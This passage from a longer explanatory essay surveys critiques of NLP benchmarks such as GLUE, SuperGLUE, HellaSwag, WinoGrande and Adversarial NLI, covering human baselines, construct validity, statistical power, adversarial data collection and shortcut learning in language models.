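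She remains sceptical about benchmarks, writing in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* in June 2026 that scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. One of her examples was a network that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. In the interview she described a system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams without being given the diagrams.

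But she no longer treats understanding as something a machine either has or lacks. She doubts there is a single notion of "real understanding", and her group now studies several dimensions of it. A chatbot can write a coherent short story, she said, and then fail in strange ways when asked questions about it.

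## The view that general-purpose leaderboards measured the wrong things

While the sceptics took the artifact findings as a reason to distrust language models, other researchers, including some who had built the leading benchmarks, thought the main fault lay in the tests. Their usual examples were GLUE and SuperGLUE, leaderboards that each reduced a model's command of English to a single number. By January 2021, models had passed the human baseline on both. According to *On General Language Understanding* (2023), either machines had achieved general language understanding or the benchmarks had failed to capture it, and most researchers seemed to accept the second explanation.

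### How GLUE pooled nine tasks

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the General Language Understanding Evaluation, combines nine tasks drawn from existing datasets that the field already regarded as difficult and interesting. In one task, a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a line from a film review is positive. In three others, it judges how close two texts are in meaning. The remaining four are natural language inference tasks, including MultiNLI and WNLI, which recasts Winograd schemas as inference questions.

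The GLUE score is the unweighted average of nine task scores, so each task counts equally. The largest test set, made up of question pairs from Quora, has 390,965 examples, while WNLI's has 147.

The strongest early system without pretrained sentence representations scored 63.7, the first GPT model 72.8 and BERT 80.2. To find out how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowd workers to do the same tasks. Workers read brief instructions and had to get at least 65% of 20 practice examples right to continue. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test examples per task, and their majority votes gave a human baseline of 87.1. The best model had 83.9 on 24 May 2019, but a Microsoft model passed the human baseline on 6 June with 87.6, and another model had reached 88.4 by early July. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's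 NLU?* (2023) reports that the human baseline later fell to 23rd place on the leaderboard.

The human score of 87.1 was a low estimate of what people can do. On the Quora questions, the workers matched the official labels 80.4% of the time, compared with 89.3% for BERT. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write instructions that fitted those labels, whereas BERT could learn how the questions were labelled from 364,000 training examples. On the examples where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT 83.5, a gap of 10.2 points instead of 6.6. The baseline was generous in one respect, because it used a majority vote of five people, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

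The average also didn't show where the gains came from. For a year, no model on the leaderboard had done better on WNLI than always giving the most common answer, which scores 65.1%. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training data, and the best score rose to 90.4%. That improvement alone adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average, more than twice the top model's 1.3-point lead over people in July.

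GLUE also included a set of expert-written inference questions that tested specific points of grammar, logic and knowledge but did not count towards the score. Models had passed the human baseline on the leaderboard, but the best models scored 0.42 on these questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a group of NLP researchers averaged 0.80.

### SuperGLUE and a margin of one question

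Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, a harder collection of tasks. They publicly asked for task proposals, received about 30, and discarded those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement over BERT. Eight tasks remained, two of them from GLUE. They weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. People scored 89.8 and the best BERT-based system scored 71.5.

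*DeBERTa* (2020) describes the Microsoft model that closed this gap. A single 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several models had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that a Google system also passed the human baseline around then. The table compares people with the combined DeBERTa system, averaging the two measures where a task has two.

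| Task | What the model must decide | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Whether a text commits its writer to a claim | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Which of two causes or effects is more plausible | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of several answers about a paragraph are true | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills a gap in a news summary | 91.5 | 94.3 |
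| RTE | Whether one text entails another | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 90.3 |

People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks, and without MultiRC they would have led DeBERTa overall by 93.1 to 92.3. The single model's average beat the human average by even less, 0.09 points. That is about the value of one correct answer on WSC, which has 146 test questions and counts for an eighth of the total. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) warned that AI systems had surpassed people on average but not on every task.

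*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) ranks humans first again on SuperGLUE, by 88.7 to 87.6, using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores. But the human score is 88.7 only if the average includes SuperGLUE's two diagnostic sets, which the official score leaves out. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa still leads by 89.9 to 89.1 under the geometric mean, so the winner changed because of the choice of tests rather than the type of average.

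### Construct validity

Critics of the benchmarks borrowed the idea of construct validity from psychology, where researchers developed it for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. To assess it, researchers can check whether the questions cover all the important parts of the ability and resemble the situations in which people will use the model. They can also check whether scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability and differ from those on tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) makes this comparison for 56 benchmarks.

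Describing shortcut learning as cheating, as people often do, can blame the model for a flaw in the benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* examines a benchmark in which a model reads the log of an AI agent playing a text-based game and has to find the step where the agent went wrong. The benchmark's creators produced the errors by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. As a side effect, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is right in 310 of 311 logs without reading the text. GPT-4.1, which has to work from the log's content, was right in 58.8%.

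The benchmark is meant to test how well a system finds mistakes, but its score measures how well the system locates the end of the reasoning. The rule's score is therefore not evidence that it finds mistakes better than GPT-4.1, and calling it cheating makes little sense. Models fine-tuned on these logs scored almost 100%, which is what their training had rewarded. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, those models lost between 31 and 99 points. The benchmark needs better logs, but the fine-tuned models had also failed to learn to find mistakes reliably.

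### Whether any set of tasks can stand for general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) took the most radical position in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is devoted to carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues thought people made the same impossible claim about GLUE and the image benchmark ImageNet.

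Critics of general-purpose leaderboards contrasted them with the competitions that began in speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, where researchers used shared data and a common scoring method. Each competition concerned a practical job, so people could check whether the data resembled that job. The critics argued that "general language understanding" is not a practical job, so there is nothing definite to compare the data with.

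They then looked at how designers chose the tasks. If a benchmark represented general ability, one would expect its tasks to come from a theory of what that ability involves, but they wrote that GLUE's creators had asked colleagues for about 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds. (That was SuperGLUE's procedure. GLUE reused established datasets, but neither approach involved such a theory.) The tasks did not systematically cover the skills needed for understanding, and they mixed knowledge of English, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which is unlimited.

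Raji and colleagues also worried about how people used the scores. They quoted Microsoft's statement that DeBERTa's result "marks an important milestone toward general AI". They cited the machine learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who objected to averaging accuracy across datasets because 80% may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

The museum comparison is weaker than the rest of the argument, because every examination is finite. A driving test can be informative even though it covers only a few streets. A sample supports a general conclusion if the examiners have defined the full range of cases and chosen sensibly from it. GLUE's designers had not defined such a range, which is a stronger objection than the limited number of tasks.

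Raji and colleagues accepted that benchmarks are useful, but wanted each one to test a specific, clearly described task. They thought adding tasks would not fix a general benchmark. For broader questions about a model's abilities, they recommended other methods, including error analysis and counterexample tests such as Niven and Kao's.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) was as critical of existing tests but more hopeful about repairing them. Samuel Bowman, who had helped create SNLI, MultiNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and George Dahl, a researcher at Google, called benchmarking "broken". They argued that a good benchmark should be valid, have reliable labels, be able to detect real differences between models, and discourage harmful social bias. They believed no existing benchmark for a difficult,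 broad language task met all four criteria.

Bowman and Dahl wrote that a valid benchmark must cover the full range of language used in its domain, and that systems should be able to reach near-human scores only by showing the required abilities. They found problems with each of the usual sources of questions. Naturally occurring text seldom isolates the skill of interest from factual knowledge. Experts tend to write questions about phenomena that experts already study. Crowd workers produce many repetitive, easy cases, as SNLI had shown. Bowman and Dahl also rejected the increasingly popular practice of keeping only questions that current models get wrong. They wanted to keep fixed tests drawn from the same source as the training data, but with better-written and better-labeled questions. They admitted that they knew of no simple test that could establish validity.

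Labels are unreliable when annotators make mistakes or reasonably disagree. Bowman and Dahl gave the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some regulators have said yes. One study they cited found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples from several inference datasets. A model that has learned the annotators' habits can outscore people on such questions without understanding the sentences better, which may partly explain the results on GLUE's Quora questions.

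Their concern about social bias differs from their other concerns, since a model can understand language well and still be biased. They included it because companies quickly put research models to use. SuperGLUE already required its users to run a gender bias test, but a large majority of papers left out the result.

### Differences too small to detect

The criterion about detecting differences drew on Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually want it to be at least 80%. To compare two models on the same questions, Card and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the questions that both models get right or both get wrong:

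$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of questions only the new model gets right, and $c$ the number only the old one gets right. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if $\chi^2$ exceeds 3.84. Suppose two models disagree on 100 of the 1,725 questions in MRPC, GLUE's test of whether news sentences are paraphrases. If the new model gets 55 of them right and the old one 45, accuracy rises by about 0.6 points, but $\chi^2$ is only 1. For the difference to be significant, the new model would need to get about 60 right, a gain of almost 1.2 points.

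Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement over the best model of May 2020 that each GLUE test set could detect with 80% power. They compared these estimates with the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record.

| Test set | Questions | Smallest detectable improvement (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
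| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Quora questions | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest sets, typical improvements were far too small to detect. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the past comparisons they examined had adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test. Low power also inflates the differences that do reach significance, because only an unusually large observed gap passes the threshold on a small test set.

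The problem gets worse as models improve. Bowman and Dahl noted that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many questions to detect. They put the cost of labelling half a million inference examples ten times each at over $1 million. These results cast doubt on which model ranked first on a leaderboard in a given month, but little doubt on the overall rise, since chance cannot explain an 18-point gain on SuperGLUE.

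### Costs that rankings leave out

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) were more concerned with what people need from a model besides accuracy than with whether accuracy was measured properly. They used the economic concept of utility, the benefit someone gets from a product, to compare what benefited users with what leaderboards rewarded.

Any gain in accuracy can help a user, but it counts on a leaderboard only if the model moves up the ranking. If a very simple model scores 78%, a better one 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%, a small, fast model that scores 85% would suit many people, yet its developers would get little credit. Most leaderboards also did not account for size, speed or energy use. GPT-3 set records on several few-shot tasks, although most researchers could not run it. Making a model fairer or better at handling unfamiliar text did not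 raise its rank either.

Developers built smaller, faster models even without encouragement from leaderboards. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, and keeps 97% of its performance. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argued that leaderboards should still encourage such work, and proposed requiring developers to report measures such as size and speed so that users could rank models by their own priorities. Their criticism would apply even to a test with no artifacts, and it is not evidence that high scores overstate understanding.

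### Reviews of later benchmarks

To examine whether the field had improved, Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found weaknesses in almost all of them. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of disputed concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The individual codings are somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

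Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include defining the ability being tested, excluding unrelated skills, sampling questions representatively, checking whether models saw the questions in training, and analysing errors. They applied these to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers have widely used to test reasoning. The problems require arithmetic and reading comprehension as well as logic, and some of the rise in scores probably came from models' earlier exposure to the questions. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but thought that claims about logical reasoning in general needed more justification. On this approach, a benchmark's validity depends on the claim its scores are used to support.

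Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major problems, such as missing instructions or wrong answers, in 25.7% of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on two leading tests of coding and computer use by almost 10% and changed the models' ranking. The 25.7% figure may be too high, because in checks against problems that people had already identified, about 40% to 60% of the agent's findings clearly matched one, though some of the rest may have been real problems that people had missed.

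### What the critics conceded to the sceptics

The critics of the benchmarks accepted the sceptics' central point that high scores did not prove understanding. Bowman and Dahl wrote that the leading systems had serious known faults and had not reached human-level competence at their tasks. But the critics' case against the tests did not imply that models lacked the abilities in question, or that larger models would fail to acquire them. Emily Bender, an author of the museum paper, doubted that models trained only on text could learn meaning, but she had argued that separately.

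Blaming the tests is open to abuse, because people can declare any test invalid once a model passes it. SuperGLUE's creators had at least stated their expectations in advance, in 2019, when they called it a "hard-to-game" measure and predicted that significant progress would require substantive innovations, including better ways of learning from few examples. DeBERTa's developers instead credited a larger version of their model with surpassing the human baseline. SuperGLUE scores alone could not show whether the test was easier to game than its creators had thought or scale was more effective than they had expected.

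## Attempts to build tests without shortcuts

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups tried to build tests that would show what models could do without shortcuts. Some filtered out questions whose answers software could guess, and some paid people to write questions that fooled a model. Others edited existing questions so that the original cues would point to the wrong answer.

### Filtering out predictable answers

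SWAG (2018) tests common sense about everyday events. Each question gives a caption from a video and four possible continuations, and the model has to pick the one that really came next. People leave annotation artifacts when they write wrong answers, so SWAG's makers had a language model write them. They then used a procedure called adversarial filtering, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, describe as follows:

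1. Generate far more wrong endings than the benchmark needs.
2. Split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Train classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, replace the generated endings that the classifiers spot most easily.
5. Repeat with new random splits until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.
6. Have people remove any generated ending that seems realistic.

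People scored 88% on SWAG and the best early models under 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT still scored 74.8% without the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending, although chance was 25%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. SWAG's endings came from a small language model whose style was so distinctive that filtering could not hide it. When the researchers filtered the same model's endings again with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from the first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

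HellaSwag used a stronger pair of models than SWAG, with GPT writing the wrong endings and BERT filtering them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. The WikiHow endings were two sentences long, to give GPT room to make mistakes that people would notice and BERT would not. One wrong ending tells drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and BERT scored 47.3%. A BERT model fine-tuned on SWAG scored only 34.6%, so little of what it had learned from SWAG carried over.

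*WinoGrande*'s filter removes whole questions instead of replacing answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, had crowd workers write pairs of sentences in the style of Winograd schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Other workers checked the sentences, and about 53,000 of 77,000 passed. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these, which they then discarded, and used it to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their algorithm, AFLite, worked on the embeddings:

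1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and have each one answer the questions it did not train on.
2. Give every question a score, the share of those classifiers that answered it correctly.
3. Discard the 500 questions with the highest scores, but none that scored below 75%.
4. Repeat until a pass discards fewer than 500 questions or fewer than 10,000 remain.

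The filter left 12,282 questions. One discarded question was about a monkey that loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can answer it by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loves. Single-word statistics of the kind Gururangan and colleagues used would not reveal this pattern, since "exciting" does not favour either answer by itself.

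RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test and 50.0% when it saw only the words near the blank. People scored 94.0%. Trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions alone, RoBERTa did no better than chance. It reached 79.1% only after the researchers restored about 31,000 questions that AFLite had removed. Those questions may have helped RoBERTa learn the task, or taught it patterns that remained in the test. AFLite could not distinguish a question with a giveaway from one that RoBERTa had understood, because the embeddings represented the whole question.

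### Writers who try to fool a model

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used human writers to find examples that a model got wrong. Each writer received a short passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled the model. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When a hypothesis fooled the model, two other workers checked the label, and a third broke ties. Writers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed this check.

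After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and asked the writers to fool it. The first model was BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The second and third rounds used several RoBERTa models, chosen at random, so that the writers could not exploit the quirks of just one. The training data included hypotheses that had failed to fool the model, but the test sets contained only those verified to have fooled it. In one test example from the third round, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. RoBERTa labeled this "neutral", but the correct label is entailment.

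The error rate in the table is the share of all the writers' hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check. The other columns give RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set, where chance is 33%. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and all three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

| Round | Writers' opponent | Verified error rate | Trained on SNLI and MultiNLI | Trained on all data | Trained on all data, hypothesis only |
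|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 18.3% | 47.6% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1% | 25.4% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 8.6% | 22.1% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

The models became harder to fool. The small rise in the error rate in the third round probably came from new kinds of text, including news, fiction and court transcripts, because the rate fell to 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. But untrained writers could still find RoBERTa's mistakes within a few attempts, a weakness that its score of about 91% on MultiNLI did not show.

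The last column is less encouraging. In the second and third rounds, seeing the passage raised RoBERTa's accuracy by less than three points. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that the questions were hard. But the hypothesis-only model also scored 13 and 9 points above chance, so the new hypotheses contained cues of their own. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33%, so the old cues no longer worked, and the first model must have learned the new ones from the Adversarial NLI training data. The new cues seem weaker than the old ones. When Namjoo and colleagues applied the six surface features from their TruthfulQA audit to other benchmarks, they found less leakage in Adversarial NLI than in SNLI or MultiNLI.

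### Small edits and tests of single skills

Another approach keeps the original question and changes as little as possible. Winograd schemas had worked this way since 2011. In a well-known example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any clue that does not depend on the changed word gives the same answer to both versions, so it must be wrong on one of them, as in Niven and Kao's mirrored questions.

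In 2020 two groups extended the idea to ordinary datasets. Divyansh Kaushik and others asked crowd workers to edit film reviews and NLI examples just enough to make a different label correct. They called the result counterfactually augmented data and used it for training as well as testing. Matt Gardner and others had experts make similar edits to the test questions of ten datasets and called the results contrast sets. Models did worse on the edited questions than on the originals, by up to 25% on some datasets. Bowman and Dahl thought this a promising way to repair a crowdsourced test, since experts can fill gaps and correct artifacts without writing every question. However, someone must check each new label.

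CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and others also published in 2020, borrows from software testing. Researchers list the skills a task requires, such as handling negation, and write many short cases for each. Some cases check a skill directly, such as whether a model recognises "The food was not good" as negative. Others change a detail that should not matter, such as a person's name, and check that the answer stays the same. A third kind adds text, such as a complaint at the end of a review, that should push the answer in a known direction. CheckList reports a failure rate for each skill instead of one overall score. High-scoring models failed many of these simple cases. But a checklist can find only the faults its writers think to test for, and passing it does not show that a model can do the whole task.

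Dynabench (2021), an online platform from Facebook's AI researchers and others, made the Adversarial NLI procedure an ongoing service where anyone could try to fool a model. Its documentation, quoted by Bowman and Dahl, gave four reasons for abandoning fixed tests: "benchmarks saturate", "benchmarks have artifacts", "researchers overfit on benchmarks" and "benchmarks can be deceiving".

### How long the new tests lasted

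Zellers and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, without better algorithms or hardware, a model would need over 100,000 years of pretraining on a single graphics card to match people on HellaSwag. Both improved, and in 2021 a system called Unicorn scored 93.9%. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, just short of the human 95.6%. Zellers and colleagues had expected something like this. They wanted researchers to build a new version against the latest models each time this happened, and to call the task solved only when nobody could build another.

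WinoGrande also held up "only briefly", according to Kocijan and colleagues, who include the sceptics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus. They attributed Unicorn's score of 91.2% to flawed questions rather than progress in common sense. Some questions could be solved by word association. In one, the reader must decide whether Justin, who has bipolar disorder, or Robert, who has anxiety, "had terrible nerves recently", and "nerves" is associated with "anxiety". Another mentions "square tablecloths" before the reader has to decide whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. By their count, 56% of the filtered questions had lost their twin, the other sentence of the pair, which was meant to prevent such shortcuts.

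Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, measured the effect of the missing twins. Their RoBERTa model, trained on WinoGrande, scored 78.3% on all the development questions but 71.5% on those that still had a twin. When they gave credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, the score fell to 58.5%. On the original Winograd schemas, the same scoring rule lowered it from 89.7% to 79.4%.

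Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that answers 71.5% of sentences correctly, with unrelated errors, would get both right in only about 51% of pairs, and chance falls from 50% to 25%. Elazar and colleagues found better evidence of artifacts by deleting the two candidates, which left fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large" that nobody could answer properly. RoBERTa still got 40% of the original Winograd pairs and 31% of the WinoGrande pairs right. AFLite had apparently removed most of the artifacts but not all, although the excess over chance on WinoGrande was only about 17 of 284 pairs.

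Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had not been fine-tuned on WinoGrande. The models had to choose between the two versions of the changed word, such as "large" and "small", and the best got only 21% of WinoGrande pairs right. The researchers concluded that earlier models owed their success mainly to large training sets, which could never cover all of common sense. As another explanation, they suggested that some WinoGrande sentences are unnatural, such as one comparing a "steel property" with a "wooden property".

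Later models weaken the conclusion. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% with only a few examples in its prompt, too few to teach it the necessary facts. It must have learned most of them in pretraining, though it may also have seen some of the questions there, since the answers to the training and development questions have been public for years.

### What adversarial collection distorts

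Bowman and Dahl objected that a question is not necessarily good because a current model gets it wrong. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores 0% and the second about 90%, although they were equally accurate on the full set. The second model scores well because about 90 of its 100 errors were on the discarded questions. Developers could therefore raise their leaderboard scores by changing which questions their models get wrong, without reducing the number of errors, for example by pretraining on different text.

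Adversarial NLI shows signs that building a test against a particular model puts that model at a disadvantage. Among models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by about four points on MultiNLI but lost to it by three to seven points on the two rounds in which writers had tried to fool RoBERTa. HellaSwag does not show the same pattern, since BERT was used to filter its examples and still scored highest of the models tested. The size of the disadvantage seems to depend on how much the models' weaknesses overlap.

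Bowman and Dahl also objected that filtering out questions the current model already answers well may leave a test that omits skills the task requires. A later model could then lose one of those skills without scoring lower. They thought adversarial questions would be better used in occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each system.

The best evidence on coverage comes from an experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), which randomly assigned workers to different ways of writing questions about Wikipedia passages. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT or a similar model, ELECTRA, while others wrote questions without a model. All groups saw the same passages, so any difference in the questions came from how they were collected.

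The bonus for fooling BERT changed what people asked. Of the 1,130 questions that did so, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary questions. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask for them. A test built from the questions that fooled BERT would therefore barely measure whether a model can find a date in a passage.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on each set of questions. Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. On a test that other researchers had written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions BERT had got wrong gave the exact answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On twelve outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT it was significantly better on nine of them, and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical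 questions, BERT scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on questions it had got wrong. An exception was DROP, whose makers had also collected it adversarially.

Nie and colleagues had found no such harm. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI stayed about the same whether they added their adversarial examples to the training data or replaced some of the ordinary examples with them. The two results are compatible because Nie and colleagues trained on a mix of adversarial and ordinary examples. In Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, too, adversarial questions did less harm when the models also trained on an existing set of 23,100 ordinary ones. Models trained only on examples that fooled a model seem to learn a distorted version of the task.

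### Training on the test set

None of these methods measures how many shortcuts remain in the finished test. In November 2025, Brown, Yang and colleagues proposed in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers measure this by trying to exploit the test themselves before release. They worked on benchmarks that ask questions about images and videos, where a model can take a shortcut by answering from the text alone. The method resembles a hypothesis-only test, except that the model learns from the test questions.

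Test designers divide the test set into five parts, train a text-only model on four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every question is scored by a model that did not train on it. They then subtract the model's score before training, to separate what it already knew from what it learned from patterns in the test. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, training without any video raised the score by 17.9 points. More than half of the counting questions had the answer "2". On CV-Bench, the gain was 13.1 points. In its questions about which object is nearer, books were the right answer in 60 of 64 cases.

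Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It probably relied on knowledge, which a designer could not remove by balancing the answers.

The researchers also used hand-written rules to remove the most predictable questions, which made up 54% of VSI-Bench. For a video model fine-tuned on similar questions, accuracy without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and accuracy with it fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The benefit of seeing the video therefore grew from 12.4 points to 16.7, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. With an automatic method adapted from AFLite, the benefit was 14.1 to 14.7 points. Even after the rule-based cuts, the model scored about two thirds as high without the video as with it. Those cuts also changed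 the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

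## The reply that broader training and larger models reduce shortcuts

The new tests changed the questions but not how models were trained. Supporters of scaling thought models relied on shortcuts because researchers had fine-tuned them on one narrow dataset at a time, or because the models were too small and had learned from too little text. Samuel Bowman argued separately that researchers were citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones.

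### The argument against narrow fine-tuning

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they cited the work on NLI artifacts, Niven and Kao's study of arguments and the HANS paper as reasons to look for an alternative to fine-tuning. They argued that the potential to exploit spurious correlations grows with "the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training distribution".

An expressive model can represent subtle combinations of cues, and in a narrow dataset the same cues run through all the examples. Developers make models large so that they can absorb a lot in pretraining, then fine-tune them on narrow datasets. A larger model could therefore rely on shortcuts more than a smaller one after the same fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues partly agreed with the sceptics that stronger learners find subtler shortcuts. They also cited evidence that larger models do not necessarily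 generalise better to unfamiliar data, so they did not propose size alone as the remedy.

Brown and colleagues' remedy was to leave out the narrow training. They expected a model that learns to predict varied text to pick up many skills, so that a prompt would only have to indicate which one to use. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while a BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples scored 69.0. They also thought that one-shot and zero-shot tests gave the fairest comparison with people, who often need only an instruction or a single example.

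"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" called fine-tuning GPT-3 a promising direction. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0 on SuperGLUE. The paper did not determine whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in pretraining. If it recognised them, it might also reuse any shortcuts it had learned for them.

GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two sentences, which is what NLI requires. On WiC, SuperGLUE's test of word senses, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, even after the researchers tried several phrasings. The low score is consistent with two explanations. Fine-tuned models may have owed much of their success on such tasks to artifacts, which GPT-3 had little chance to learn. Or, as Brown and colleagues suggested, GPT-3 may have trouble looking back to compare two pieces of text because it processes text only from left to right.

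Broad training also carries a risk, because text from the web may contain the test questions, and memorised answers can inflate a score just as annotation artifacts can. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the overlaps, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. They therefore flagged test examples that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. They flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. However, they found 132 of the original Winograd schemas in the training text, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the unflagged schemas.

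If narrow fine-tuning causes shortcut learning, a prompted model should lose less accuracy than a fine-tuned one on questions where the dataset's shortcuts give the wrong answer. An equal loss would suggest that the shortcuts came from pretraining or the model's design.

### Prediction loss as evidence of progress

Supporters of scaling could also point to prediction loss, a measure that did not depend on crowd workers. In SNLI, crowd workers had to write contradictions on request, and their writing habits helped reveal the labels. Measuring prediction loss requires neither sentences written on request nor such labels.

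Kaplan and colleagues checked whether the improvement in loss was limited to one source of text. They trained their models on 20.3 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and rated favourably, then measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and a general collection of web pages. The loss was somewhat higher on these sources, but as models grew it fell almost in parallel with the loss on the Reddit-linked text. A model's loss on the Reddit-linked text predicted its loss elsewhere, regardless of how long it had trained.

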